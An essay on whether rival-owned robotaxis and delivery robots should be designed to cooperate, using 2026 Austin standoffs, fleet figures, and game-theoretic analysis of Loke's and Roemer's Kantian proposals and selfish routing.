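# Cooperation between autonomous vehicles and urban robots that have different owners

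## Machines with different owners on shared streets, and what cooperation between them means

Researchers in robotics, transport and machine ethics study cooperation between automated vehicles and urban robots that share streets and sidewalks but work for different owners. An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself for all or part of a trip, and a robotaxi is one that passengers hire by the ride. Urban robots are mobile robots that do other jobs in public space, such as delivering meals, cleaning streets or patrolling car parks. Engineers have studied teams of robots under a single controller for decades. Rival companies' machines raise a different problem, because each company has reason to get its own passengers and parcels through first, and no company can direct the others' machines.

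In a short commentary, *Designed to Cooperate*, Seng Loke (2021), a computer scientist at Deakin University in Australia, argued that autonomous vehicles and urban robots with different owners should be designed to try cooperation first and consider alternatives only if problems arise. Whether that is good advice depends partly on what counts as cooperation, because the word covers several things that can occur separately on a street.

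### Two standoffs in Austin

On 3 November 2026 Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Tesla Cybercab in Austin, Texas, posted a photograph from inside the car. It showed a Jaguar belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, nose to nose with the Cybercab, whose screen still read "Arriving soon". Dowling said that the Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane, while a second Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. A later photograph from the street shows the Cybercab stuck between the two. Alvarez (2026) based the article *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* on Dowling's posts. The article includes no comment from either company on the incident and omits how long the standoff lasted and how it ended.

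The positions of the three cars are still enough to work out roughly what each could have detected, signalled and done. The Cybercab's sensors would have picked up one car facing it in its own lane and another close behind, but could not have detected what Waymo's software would do next. The Cybercab could go neither forward nor back, so it had almost no useful move. Its horn or flashing lights could have signalled that something was wrong, but hardly "back up two metres and I can get out of your way". The Waymo in front could have ended the standoff by reversing or, if traffic allowed, by steering across to its proper side. The Waymo behind could have backed off to give the Cybercab room. The Cybercab therefore depended on another company's cars to move.

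If Dowling's account is right, the trouble started when the Waymo broke an ordinary traffic rule by turning into the wrong lane. Had it turned into the correct one, no cooperation would have been needed.

In October, a pedestrian in Austin filmed a Waymo, a Cybercab and a Zoox (the boxy robotaxi of an Amazon subsidiary) in a three-way deadlock. The Waymo and the Zoox had met head-on between two rows of parked cars, and the Cybercab was stuck with them. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report on the video, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room, but repeated shuffling did not clear the street. Human drivers would settle who goes first with a look or a wave. The report blames the structure of the industry more than any fault in one car, because each company's software decides alone and the cars cannot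 exchange messages across brands.

In *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post on the same encounter, Herger (2026) offers another explanation: developers trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. This is plausible, though a short video isn't enough to test it. InsideEVs, writing about an earlier standoff in San Francisco, likewise listed informal negotiation, improvisation and nonverbal communication among the things people manage easily and robotaxis do not.

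### Who runs the machines

Rival fleets have only recently become dense enough to meet on shared streets. A fleet here means vehicles or robots run by one operator, which can direct them centrally. In late May 2026, Tesla had 42 robotaxis on the Texas register and Waymo had 577, according to the first official count, reported in Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). By 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Tesla's Cybercabs alone reached 1,107 by the end of November, after the company registered 285 on Thanksgiving Day, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026).

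These are registrations, and a registered car may not be carrying anyone. In mid-November, Austin was still the only place where the public could ride in a Cybercab. Miles driven are a better measure of whose cars are on the road. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more miles in Austin than Waymo's for a single week, while Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla across the United States.

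Waymo's recall filings of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles. The company provides over half a million trips a week in 15 cities, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting site that collected its figures. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The cars are heavily concentrated in some cities. Bloomberg counted more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 300 in Austin, in figures that Herger (2026) reproduced in September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. In mid-November Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, after California's vehicle regulator barred it from freeways there, so for now its passenger trips stay on the city streets where standoffs happen. Competitors are moving onto the same streets. Zoox was offering free rides in San Francisco by September, according to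 TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco* (2026).

Sidewalk robots are deployed in roughly similar numbers. Serve Robotics (2026), a delivery company that split off from Uber in 2021, says it has deployed more than 2,000 robots across the United States, serving over 4,000 restaurants. That is the company's own running total, and fewer robots may be working on any given day.

Within a fleet, one company can in principle decide which vehicle gives way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the American road safety regulator that it owned every vehicle potentially affected and had information about the software on each. The recall concerned cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. An owner in that position can change the behaviour of all its cars together. Waymo and Tesla share no owner, software or dispatcher. To coordinate,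 their cars have traffic law, the movements each can observe in the other, lights and horns, and any messages the companies might one day agree to exchange.

Common ownership makes coordination possible but doesn't guarantee it. On 6 December 2025, a resident filmed two Waymo cars apparently touching on a narrow dead-end street in San Francisco while a third approached and stopped. Hoodline (2025) reported that drivers were stuck behind them in a small traffic jam, and that a second video appears to show a Waymo employee arriving to deal with it. Banafa, an expert interviewed in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, said that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, and that in tight spots this caution can turn into indecision. If Banafa is right, these cars with one owner behaved much as cars with three owners did in Austin ten months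 later.

### Payoffs, equilibria and dilemmas

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe these situations. Its basic tool is the payoff table, which lists what each party gets from every combination of choices.

In this example, two robotaxis from rival fleets reach a crowded junction on crossing streets, and neither has a clear exit on the far side. Each can wait behind the line until there is space, or enter at once and sit in the middle. The table gives invented delays in seconds, car A's first and car B's second, so lower numbers are better.

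| | B waits | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 20, 20 | 50, 10 |
| **A enters** | 10, 50 | 40, 40 |

The players are the two companies, whose software chooses the cars' moves. Suppose each company cares only about its own car's delay. If B waits, A loses 10 seconds by entering and 20 by waiting. If B enters, A loses 40 seconds by entering and 50 by waiting. Entering is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both cars enter and each loses 40 seconds.

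Both cars entering is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both would do better if they both waited, since each would then lose only 20 seconds. Moving from "both enter" to "both wait" is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from "both wait" to "A enters, B waits" is not, because A saves 10 seconds but B loses 30.

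In a social dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. A public promise to cooperate does not resolve it. If B's company promised that its cars would always wait, A's best move would still be to enter, and with more confidence than before. Resolving the dilemma requires changing either the delays or what the companies build their software to minimise.

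The narrow street in October has a different structure. In a simplified version, two cars meet nose to nose, and each can hold its ground or reverse. If both hold, each loses, say, 300 seconds before somebody comes to sort it out. If one reverses, it loses 30 seconds and the other loses 5. If both reverse, each loses 40 seconds and they have to start again. Mutual holding is not an equilibrium, since either car would save 270 seconds by reversing alone. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one car reverses. Companies that cared only about their own delay would both want the deadlock to end, and would disagree only about whose car should move. On these figures, the cars are stuck because they have no agreed order. Making them less selfish would help little, since both could then keep reversing.

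This result depends on the figures, though. Suppose a company treats reversing among pedestrians, counting both lost time and danger, as equivalent to 400 seconds of delay. Holding is then its best move whatever the other car does, and if both companies calculate this way, the deadlock becomes an equilibrium. If one car reversed, the combined loss would still fall from 600 seconds to 405, but that car's owner would be 100 seconds worse off, so reversing would be a Pareto improvement only if the other owner made up the difference. Which description fits the October street depends on how each company's software weighs delay against risk, which can't be determined from the video.

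Two cars running identical software can also get stuck. If they meet in mirror-image positions and follow the same fixed rule, they will make the same move, so both hold, or both reverse and then both come forward again. A random choice can break the tie. If each car reverses with probability one half in each round, the two make different moves half the time, and the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is 1 in 32. A dispatcher who can see both cars could break the tie with a single instruction.

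### Five words for getting along

Coordination means fitting actions together so that they do not clash, whether or not the parties' interests conflict. Cars coordinate when they all drive on the right, or when one reverses while the other waits. The term implies no particular motive and does not mean that anyone makes a sacrifice.

Loke starts from the dictionary definition of cooperation, "doing something together" or "working together toward a shared aim". Most people use the word this way, but the definition is a little loose here because it includes parties who have no reason to do anything else. A tighter definition is acting with others toward an outcome that serves all of them, even when a party could gain by acting alone, which is when cooperation gets difficult. In the junction table, both cars cooperate by waiting.

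Loke also uses a second sense of cooperation, based on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, under which an agent should act only on a maxim that it could will everyone to follow. In Loke's terms, a party has an intention to cooperate if it takes account of others' actions and tries to apply this test. Loke acknowledges that the two senses can diverge, because a machine that applies the test may find that it is best for everyone to act separately.

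*Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, by Ana Paiva, Fernando Santos and Francisco Santos (2018), defines pro-social behaviour as people or agents performing costly actions that benefit others, such as helping, giving to charity, providing information and sharing resources. A looser definition, probably more useful for machines, counts any behaviour that benefits others, whether or not it is costly to the machine or its owner. Loke, for example, mentions robots that warn one another of hazards. A delivery robot that has already detected a broken paving slab can share the slab's location with very little effort. Such a warning barely qualifies under the stricter definition, even though a city would want robots to give it.

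Altruism is narrower still. It means benefiting others at a net loss that the giver does not expect to recover. Altruism in people usually raises questions about motives, but for a delivery robot it is more practical to ask who bears the loss. When the robot loses time by helping others, either the company or the waiting customer bears the delay, and the act is altruistic if that party has no prospect of being compensated.

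Following rules requires none of this. In November 2026 a driver on Brannan Street in San Francisco came across 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van. According to Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, the van was apparently standing in the second lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. On that account, the queue formed because each car obeyed the road marking. The rule is sensible because it helps prevent head-on collisions, a danger illustrated by the wrong-lane Waymo in Austin. But a rule covers only the situations its drafters had in mind, and this one includes no instruction for the tenth car in a queue to take another street.

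### Four hard cases

The definitions are harder to apply to particular machines. When a dispatcher moves two of the company's own cars through the crowded junction, one party picks both the row and the column in the payoff table. The total delay is 40 seconds if both cars wait and 60 or 80 otherwise, so the dispatcher has both wait. The cars act exactly as two cooperating cars from rival companies would, but this is coordination because the dispatcher has nothing to gain by choosing otherwise. Loke makes a similar distinction, noting that robotaxis in one fleet may be coordinated centrally instead of cooperating directly from vehicle to vehicle.

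Interests can conflict within a single fleet too, but somebody has the authority to settle those conflicts, whereas only the law can settle one between Waymo and Tesla. A fleet's cars carry different passengers, and a dispatcher who delays one rider to speed up another is choosing between two people who never agreed to it. Waymo's cars in Austin also take their bookings through Uber, another company with its own concerns.

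Loke gives the example of two delivery robots from different makers that meet at a narrow stretch of sidewalk. They should go through in single file to leave room for pedestrians, Loke argues, even if this makes their own trips somewhat longer. Several of the definitions apply at once. Settling which robot goes first is coordination. The manoeuvre is also pro-social toward the pedestrians, even in the strict sense of Paiva and her co-authors, if, for example, each robot loses 10 seconds and eight pedestrians save 5 seconds each, so that the owners lose 20 seconds in total and the pedestrians gain 40. Whether the robots also cooperate with each other depends on whether the arrangement serves both owners, for instance because a city that finds its sidewalks blocked may ban all such robots. If the city requires single file and both makers have programmed their robots to comply, the same movements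 are rule-following.

An observer on the sidewalk could not tell which explanation was correct. One test would be to put the robots on a crowded stretch slightly wider than the rule specifies and watch whether they still fall into line. Any test of cooperation between machines has this problem, because good behaviour in the expected case is compatible with nearly every explanation of it.

The third case is a robot that stops to help a rival's broken robot. Loke lists this among the things cooperative robots might do and adds that the form of help would depend on the fault and the robots' abilities. A single act of help is clearly pro-social, since it takes the helper's time and benefits someone else. Whether it counts as cooperation is less clear, because the broken robot contributes nothing and the two share no task.

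A company that stops to help a rival's broken robot is being altruistic if the rival will never return the favour. If two fleets help each other, both can gain. Suppose that helping takes 5 minutes and saves the broken robot's owner 40 minutes of waiting for a technician. If each fleet has about as many breakdowns as it attends, each saves a net 35 minutes per breakdown. The practice then works like mutual insurance, and cooperation is a good name for it. It is also a social dilemma, because a fleet would do better still if its rivals always stopped and its own robots never did.

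In the last case, two fleets cooperate to keep a third out. At a row of pick-up bays outside a railway station, for example, fleets A and B might agree that their cars will each hold a bay until another car from either fleet is ready to take it, so that fleet C can hardly ever stop there. If each fleet runs 100 rides an hour from the station, and A and B save a minute per ride while C's rides each take four minutes longer, then A and B together save 200 minutes an hour, and C and its passengers lose 400.

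This is cooperation by the dictionary definition, since the two fleets are working together toward a shared aim. It also meets the tighter definition, because the outcome serves both parties and each gives up the chance to drive off early. When one of A's cars idles so that B can have the bay, even the strict definition of pro-social behaviour applies, because A accepts a disadvantage and B benefits. The scheme is a Pareto improvement if only A and B are counted, but not if C is included, because C is worse off. Competition law has separate rules for agreements between rivals, but the definitions themselves are a problem because each can be met without considering anyone outside the arrangement.

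Loke's Kantian test, under which a party considers what action it would want "all of us" to take, does somewhat better here. Fleet A could hardly want every pair of fleets in the city to hold bays against everyone else, since other pairs would soon shut it out. But the test rules out the scheme only if "us" includes C. Software that counts only its partners can apply the same test and approve the scheme. Even a test that included all three fleets could leave out the cyclist trying to get past the row of idling cars.

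## The argument that such machines should try cooperation first

Loke's position paper runs to a few pages and mixes argument with examples. Its case comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Roads, kerbs, parking spaces and sidewalks are scarce, and a growing number of machines have to share them.
2. The machines have different owners, whose aims conflict.
3. In most of the situations that result, everybody does better if the machines cooperate.
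4. A machine that uses shared public space and declines to cooperate is behaving wrongly.
5. Designers should therefore build cooperation in from the start.

In the conclusion, Loke wants cooperation to have the same standing as privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into a system from the start. Loke also suggests certifying robots as cooperative before they are allowed to work in public.

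Few people would dispute the premise about scarcity, but it doesn't favor cooperation over other responses to crowding. A city can also keep machines out, as San Francisco did when it severely restricted delivery robots, or give them their own lanes. Loke accepts that regulation has a part to play. The case for cooperation therefore depends on the other premises, which are hard to judge without knowing what a machine that "cooperates first" would do.

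### Two principles from Kant

Kant's categorical imperative tests maxims, which are plans of action together with their purposes. His best-known example is borrowing money on a promise that the borrower does not mean to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would stop working, so the maxim fails the test.

Loke takes two design principles from this. One is that "cooperate first" is itself a rule everyone could adopt, so engineers can write it into every machine as a default. The other is that a machine should decide each case by what Loke calls the K-question: "what action would I want all of us to take?" Game theorists usually have each party choose the action that is best for it given what the others do.

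Before Loke's paper, Powers (2006) argued in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* that rules suit machines because computers can process them, and that Kant's formula offers a procedure programmers could formalise. Powers considered three readings of the formula. In the first, a program would deduce actions from facts and check them for consistency. In the second, it would use commonsense logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. In the third, it would treat ethical deliberation like revising a set of beliefs that must cohere. "Cooperate first" fits the commonsense reading best, since the machine cooperates by default until it learns of a problem.

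The K-question comes from the Yale economist John Roemer, who calls this way of choosing Kantian optimization. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, defined a simple Kantian equilibrium as the action that every party would prefer if all had to take the same one. In symbols, let V(E, …, E) be what a party gets when everyone chooses E. Then E* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if V(E*, …, E*) is at least as large as V(E, …, E) for every available E and for every party.

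A party that reasons this way can be entirely selfish. It looks only at its own payoff, but it compares only outcomes in which everyone acts alike, so it never considers exploiting someone else's restraint. Roemer distinguishes this from altruism. Two people may build a house together because each needs shelter, even if neither cares whether the other has it. A robotaxi's software could likewise answer the K-question using only its owner's costs.

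It is doubtful how Kantian this approach is. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) describes the connection as "quite loose" and mentions another interpretation, rule utilitarianism, which judges a rule by the results of everyone following it. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, Itai Sher and two other critics discussed Roemer's book in a journal symposium (Erasmus University Rotterdam, *New issue EJPE now available*, 2020). In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020), Roemer wrote that they had led him to rethink a number of claims, and admitted that he had been ambiguous about Kantian optimization. The definitions also differ, since Kant tests a maxim, including its purpose, while Roemer's equilibrium picks out only an action. The K-question therefore has to be justified by how well it works rather than by its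 association with Kant.

### A branch across the sidewalk

Loke's main illustration is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. In a sidewalk version, two delivery robots from different companies, A and B, might reach a fallen branch. They can push it aside together, or either can take a detour, but neither can move it alone. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

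| | B pushes | B detours |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A detours** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

"Cooperate first" and the K-question both lead the robots to push, since each then gets 4 instead of 3. If A cannot count on B and believes that B will push with probability p, pushing yields 4p on average and detouring always yields 3, so A should push only if p is above 3/4. At p = 0.7, for example, pushing averages 2.8, so A should detour. It is a Nash equilibrium for both robots to push, and also for both to detour, so two sensible robots could go on detouring for years.

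Loke calls cooperation clearly the best strategy in this game, but concedes in the paper's conclusion that a party who tries to cooperate may end up disadvantaged. Loke's full advice is to cooperate first and look for alternatives if there are problems, which makes more sense when the same fleets keep meeting. Suppose A thinks B's fleet is equally likely to always push or never push. Pushing at the first branch gives A 2 points on average, 1 less than the detour, but A then knows which kind of fleet B has. At each later branch, that knowledge gains A 1 point if B's fleet pushes and nothing if it doesn't, or half a point on average. Two later meetings are therefore enough, on average, to make up for the point lost at the first branch, and any further meetings leave A ahead.

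The two principles lead to different actions when acting alone is better for everyone, as in Loke's example of a rabbit that is bigger and tastier than the stag. Suppose the branch is so heavy that the time needed to clear it together lowers the payoff for joint pushing from 4 to 2, while a detour is still worth 3. Robots that cooperate first get 2 each, but robots that ask the K-question take the detour and get 3 each.

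The K-question is therefore the better guide, because a robot that uses it checks whether cooperation is worthwhile. Loke once phrases the default more cautiously, as "cooperate when you can and where appropriate". A robot following that rule still needs a way to decide when cooperation is appropriate, and the K-question is the obvious candidate.

In a social dilemma, asking the K-question leads machines to cooperate, as Loke hopes. At the crowded junction described earlier, each car loses 20 seconds if both wait and 40 if both enter. Cars that ask the K-question compare only these two outcomes, so both wait, even though each would save 10 seconds by entering alone.

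Roemer found an exception in which the Kantian answer is less than full cooperation. It arises when the parties may randomise and the gain from taking advantage is large. Suppose that the cars still lose 20 seconds each if both wait, but a car that enters alone now loses no time while the other loses 30 seconds, and each loses 25 if both enter. Entering is still the selfish choice whatever the other car does. If each car waits with probability p, the average delay per car is 15p² − 20p + 25 seconds. This is lowest at p = 2/3, where it is about 18.3 seconds, compared with 20 if both always wait. Two Kantian cars would therefore each enter a third of the time. Taking turns would reduce the average delay further, to 15 seconds.

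### Two robots at a doorway

Taking turns requires the machines to do different things, and the K-question is poorly suited to that. An example is two robots on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for one. Higher numbers are again better.

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |
| **A goes** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If "all of us" must do the same thing, the two robots can either both go, and get 0 each, or both wait, and get 1 each. Waiting gives the better result, so both wait indefinitely.

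Randomising helps a little. If the other robot goes with probability g, a selfish robot averages 4(1 − g) by going and 1 + g by waiting. These are equal at g = 0.6, the selfish mixed equilibrium, where each robot averages 1.6. A robot that applies the K-question instead chooses the g that would give it the highest average if both robots used it. That average is 1 + 4g − 5g², which peaks at 1.8 when g = 0.4.

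The gain is smaller than it looks, because exactly one robot goes 48% of the time in both the selfish and the Kantian pair. The Kantian pair does better only because it blocks the doorway less often (16% of the time, compared with 36% for the selfish pair) and hesitates more often (36% compared with 16%), and hesitating does less harm than blocking.

A rule that assigns roles does far better. If the robot leaving the building always goes first, it gets 4 and the robot that waits gets 2, so robots that leave as often as they enter average 3. Even 2 is more than the 1.8 a robot could expect from the best shared probability.

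Roemer proved that simple Kantian equilibria are efficient in games where more of one party's action always moves the other parties' payoffs in the same direction, as when fishers deplete a shared lake. The doorway lacks this property because a robot that goes wants the other to wait, while a robot that waits wants the other to go. Roemer found a similar problem in the "battle of the sexes", a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The Kantian probabilities always give better results than the selfish mixed equilibrium in this game, but in some versions both players would still prefer another outcome.

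The K-question works better if the machines apply it to rules, before anyone knows which machine will be entering and which leaving. Roemer does this for games with unequal roles by imagining that chance assigns the roles at the start. The rule "whoever is leaving goes first" then passes easily, but so do "whoever is entering goes first" and a rule based on serial numbers, and the K-question gives no reason to prefer any of them.

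If company A chooses "leaving first" and company B chooses "entering first", both robots go when A's robot is leaving, and both wait when A's robot is entering. They average 0.5 each, well below the 1.6 of two selfish robots. The K-question is useful here only if every maker has adopted the same convention.

*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) lists a high price of miscoordination and computational intractability among the problems with Kantian equilibria. The second problem casts doubt on Powers's hope that Kantian rules would be easy to compute. A line of algebra is enough to find the rule for a doorway with two options, but not for a street full of vehicles with dozens of options each. This is one more reason to work out rules in advance instead of having each machine calculate them on the spot.

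### Loyalty to the passenger

One objection to trying cooperation first comes from the same conflict between owners that Loke treats as the problem to solve. A passenger has paid for the ride, and a car that holds back at a junction seems to give away that passenger's time. Loke grants that stakeholders' requirements may contradict the cooperative action and leaves open what a machine should do then.

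One defence of a car that waits rather than block a junction is that its passenger benefits too. Passengers lose half as much time at the junction when every car waits as when every car enters, though this benefit depends on the other cars waiting. A stronger defence is that loyalty to a customer has always had limits. No passenger can order a taxi driver through a red light, and a city could treat blocking a junction the same way. But the law would then decide what the car should do, and the car would need no disposition to cooperate beyond obeying it.

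Urgent trips are a harder case. Most people would want all cars to make way for one carrying a patient to hospital, since anyone may be the patient one day. So the K-question has a clear answer when the trip really is urgent. But every company would gain by describing more of its trips as urgent, and another company's car cannot check whether they are.

### Whether everybody does better

Loke's account of the benefits of cooperation relies largely on an earlier review, *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Loke, 2017), which surveyed work on vehicles that cooperate, including vehicles that help one another find parking. The position paper concludes that many urban situations resemble the Stag Hunt. This is an empirical claim that may not hold, and the argument for cooperation depends heavily on it. In the invented payoffs above, a drop from 4 to 2 was enough to make cooperation pointless.

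Even where cooperation produces an overall gain, the parties may be too different to agree on what "the same action" is. Suppose a large fleet's cars spend a total of 100 hours a day at the kerb and a small fleet's spend 4, and both fleets ought to cut back. Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, offers two ways to extend Kantian reasoning to such cases. In the multiplicative version, each party asks whether it would like everyone to change by the same percentage. A 10% cut takes 10 hours from the large fleet and 24 minutes from the small one. In the additive version, the question is about everyone changing by the same amount. A two-hour cut removes only 2% of the large fleet's kerb time but half of the small fleet's.

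Roemer shows that the multiplicative version is efficient for fishers who each keep their own catch, and the additive version for hunters who share the catch equally. The right version therefore depends on how the parties divide the proceeds, and rival fleets have not agreed on a division. Grillo (2026) proposes treating strategies as alike when they give every party an equal gain over the selfish outcome. This would avoid the choice between percentages and hours, but each fleet would need to know how much the others would gain, and companies have good reason to withhold or distort these figures.

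"Everybody" is also ambiguous here. When Loke's two delivery robots went in single file on a narrow sidewalk, each lost 10 seconds, but the pedestrians saved more than that in total. If the robots ask the K-question and count only their owners' delays, they will travel side by side, because each then saves 10 seconds. They would be cooperating with each other but blocking the sidewalk. Roemer mentions a much grimmer example from Stone Age New Guinea, where young men cooperated closely within their tribe, partly to fight other tribes.

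Including pedestrians among "all of us" doesn't fix this by itself. A delivery robot will never be a pedestrian, so software that counts only the robot's time could approve a rule that makes pedestrians step aside. Loke doubts that the K-question can be used in a group of machines and humans, because a machine might not be able to answer it adequately. The question works better if the company's managers ask it, since they walk on sidewalks themselves. Otherwise the machine has to give weight to pedestrians' delays directly, which is a different mechanism from Roemer's.

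### The only cooperator on the street

Loke's premise is that all do better if all cooperate. But if a company programs its machines to cooperate and its rivals do not, it may do worse than if it had never tried.

*Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) analyses the problem in a game where two players contribute to something that benefits both. For example, suppose two fleets each decide how much work to do on reporting hazards and moving obstacles. Each unit of work is worth 1 to each fleet, and a fleet that does x units loses x²/2. A selfish fleet does 1 unit whatever the other does, so two selfish fleets end up with 1.5 each. Two Kantian fleets do 2 units each and end up with 2 each.

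When a Kantian fleet meets a selfish one, it contributes about 1.62 units, the level at which scaling both fleets' contributions up or down by the same factor would not raise its payoff. Its payoff is 1.31, less than if it had been selfish, while the selfish fleet's is 2.12.

Sloev and Lianos propose that the Kantian fleet apply the same test only to work beyond the selfish level of 1 unit. The selfish fleet does no extra work, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the Kantian fleet can no longer assume that its rival's work would grow with its own. It does 1 unit, and both fleets get 1.5. Two Kantian fleets can still get 2 each, but both stopping at the selfish level also passes the test, and Sloev and Lianos simply assume that they choose the better outcome. The change also requires a baseline that both sides recognise. In this game the selfish level is the same whatever the other fleet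 does, which is rarely true in traffic.

Roemer's position is more cautious than Loke's use of it might suggest. Roemer writes that the selfish equilibrium is the rational solution in a truly one-off encounter, and that the Kantian question becomes natural only where experience or convention has created trust. Many people are "conditional Kantians", who cooperate once enough others do. Cooperation of this kind can be fragile. If one of five fleets always cooperates, and the other four cooperate when at least one, two, three and four other fleets do, respectively, then all five cooperate. If the unconditional fleet leaves, the fleet that needs four partners has only three and stops, the one that needs three then has only two and stops, and so on until no fleet cooperates.

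Cooperative designs might spread by doing well. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) models populations in which successful preferences multiply and nobody can see anyone else's preferences. In this model, a mixture of selfishness and Kantian morality is stable, and the weight on morality depends on how much individuals tend to meet others with the same preferences. In the original junction example, a car would wait only if it gave the Kantian question a weight of more than one third.

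When fleets keep to separate districts, their machines mostly meet others from the same fleet, which favours cooperative software. This advantage is missing where fleets mix freely on the same streets, which is the situation that worries Loke. The analogy with evolution is loose, since companies choose their software deliberately, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation to become dominant without help. Roemer had claimed that Kantians drive selfish players to extinction in games of pure coordination, but Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, found that this does not always happen even in those games.

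Human road users are no more dependable as partners. In a trust experiment that Roemer reinterprets, one player could give money to another, the experimenters multiplied it, and the second player decided how much to return. Of 34 first players, 11 gave everything, as a Kantian would, and three of their partners returned the matching share. Machines may fare worse, because people consider it acceptable to exploit them, according to research that *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) reviews.

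### From useful to ethical

Even if cooperation is profitable in most cases, a machine that declines it doesn't necessarily act wrongly, because a fleet that turns down a profitable arrangement may just be badly run.

To support the argument, Loke draws on Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, which predicts that people will regard behaviour that solves some problem of cooperation as morally good. Loke suggests that machines that cooperate can then "in some way be viewed as moral machines", but adds that this needs further thought. It does, because the theory predicts only what people regard as good. Their approval is useful evidence about which robots a city will tolerate, but it can't show that the robots deserve it. Two fleets that hold station bays for each other have also solved a problem of cooperation, but passengers of a third fleet kept out of those bays would not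 call the result moral.

Loke also distinguishes rational from ethical cooperation, and notes that it may sometimes be ethical to cooperate even when doing so disadvantages the individual. A duty to cooperate would matter most in those cases, where the argument from mutual benefit does not apply.

Kant's own test might be a better basis for "cooperate first", but it supports the rule less than Loke assumes. If everyone could adopt a rule, that shows only that the rule is permissible, and many other rules pass too, such as "obey the traffic rules and otherwise keep out of everyone's way". To establish a duty, Loke would have to show that refusing to cooperate fails the test. Kant argues this way against refusing to help others. A world in which nobody helps is conceivable, but no one can consistently want it, since everyone may need help at some point. The argument carries over fairly well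 to robots, since any company's robot can break down in the middle of a crossing. But it supports only helping some of the time, which is much less than trying cooperation first in every encounter.

It is also unclear who would be doing wrong if a machine did not try cooperation first. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens challenged designers of ethical machines to build one that is both rational and free, as Kant's standard requires, and also perfectly ethical, as the field wants. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, describes the challenge as seemingly impossible. Whether or not such a machine can be built, a delivery robot that runs the software it was shipped with is hard to blame.

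The premise is more convincing if it is about the company, which acts wrongly when it puts a machine into shared space without reasonably providing for the other users. Loke sometimes writes this way, describing the design of cooperative machines as the ethical act. On this reading, engineers and managers ask the K-question months before any robot reaches a doorway, so they have time to compare rules and consult the makers of other robots. They can also be held to account for their answer.

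This also shows a weakness in the comparison with privacy by design. A company can protect its customers' data whatever its rivals do, but however well it designs its robots, it can't make them cooperate at a doorway with robots that follow the opposite rule. Requiring each machine to be "cooperative" would leave the two companies in the doorway example averaging 0.5. A useful requirement would have to include the rule, and either the companies would have to agree on it or somebody with authority over both would have to choose it.

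## What happens when each vehicle or fleet serves only itself: routes, parking and empty cars

A standoff like those in Austin delays a handful of cars for a few minutes. Selfish behaviour probably does a city more harm through things that vehicles do all day, such as picking a route, waiting for the next trip and driving empty to collect somebody. Transport researchers have estimated this harm, and their figures give some idea of how much cooperation could prevent.

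### Two roads across town

The standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads between the same two places. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, so it takes half an hour when half the cars use it and an hour when they all do.

A driver who wants the quickest trip has no reason to take the wide road, because the narrow one never takes longer than an hour. So everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour on it. If only a share x of drivers took it, the average trip would take x² + (1 − x) hours, which is lowest at x = 1/2, at 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is the average travel time when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest possible average. Here it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

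An even split would make no driver worse off, but on any given day only half would gain. Those on the narrow road would get through in 30 minutes, while the others would still spend an hour on the wide road. Drivers who took turns would average 45 minutes each. Cars that applied Loke's K-question and could randomise would reach the same average, because the best rule for all of them to follow would be to take the narrow road with probability one half. Any one car could still save half an hour by taking the narrow road on a day when it was meant to take the wide one.

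Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that when drivers each choose their own fastest route, their total travel time is at worst 4/3 of the minimum possible on any road network where the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. The proof also assumes that the amount of traffic is fixed, that each driver is a negligible part of it, and that drivers know exactly how long each route takes.

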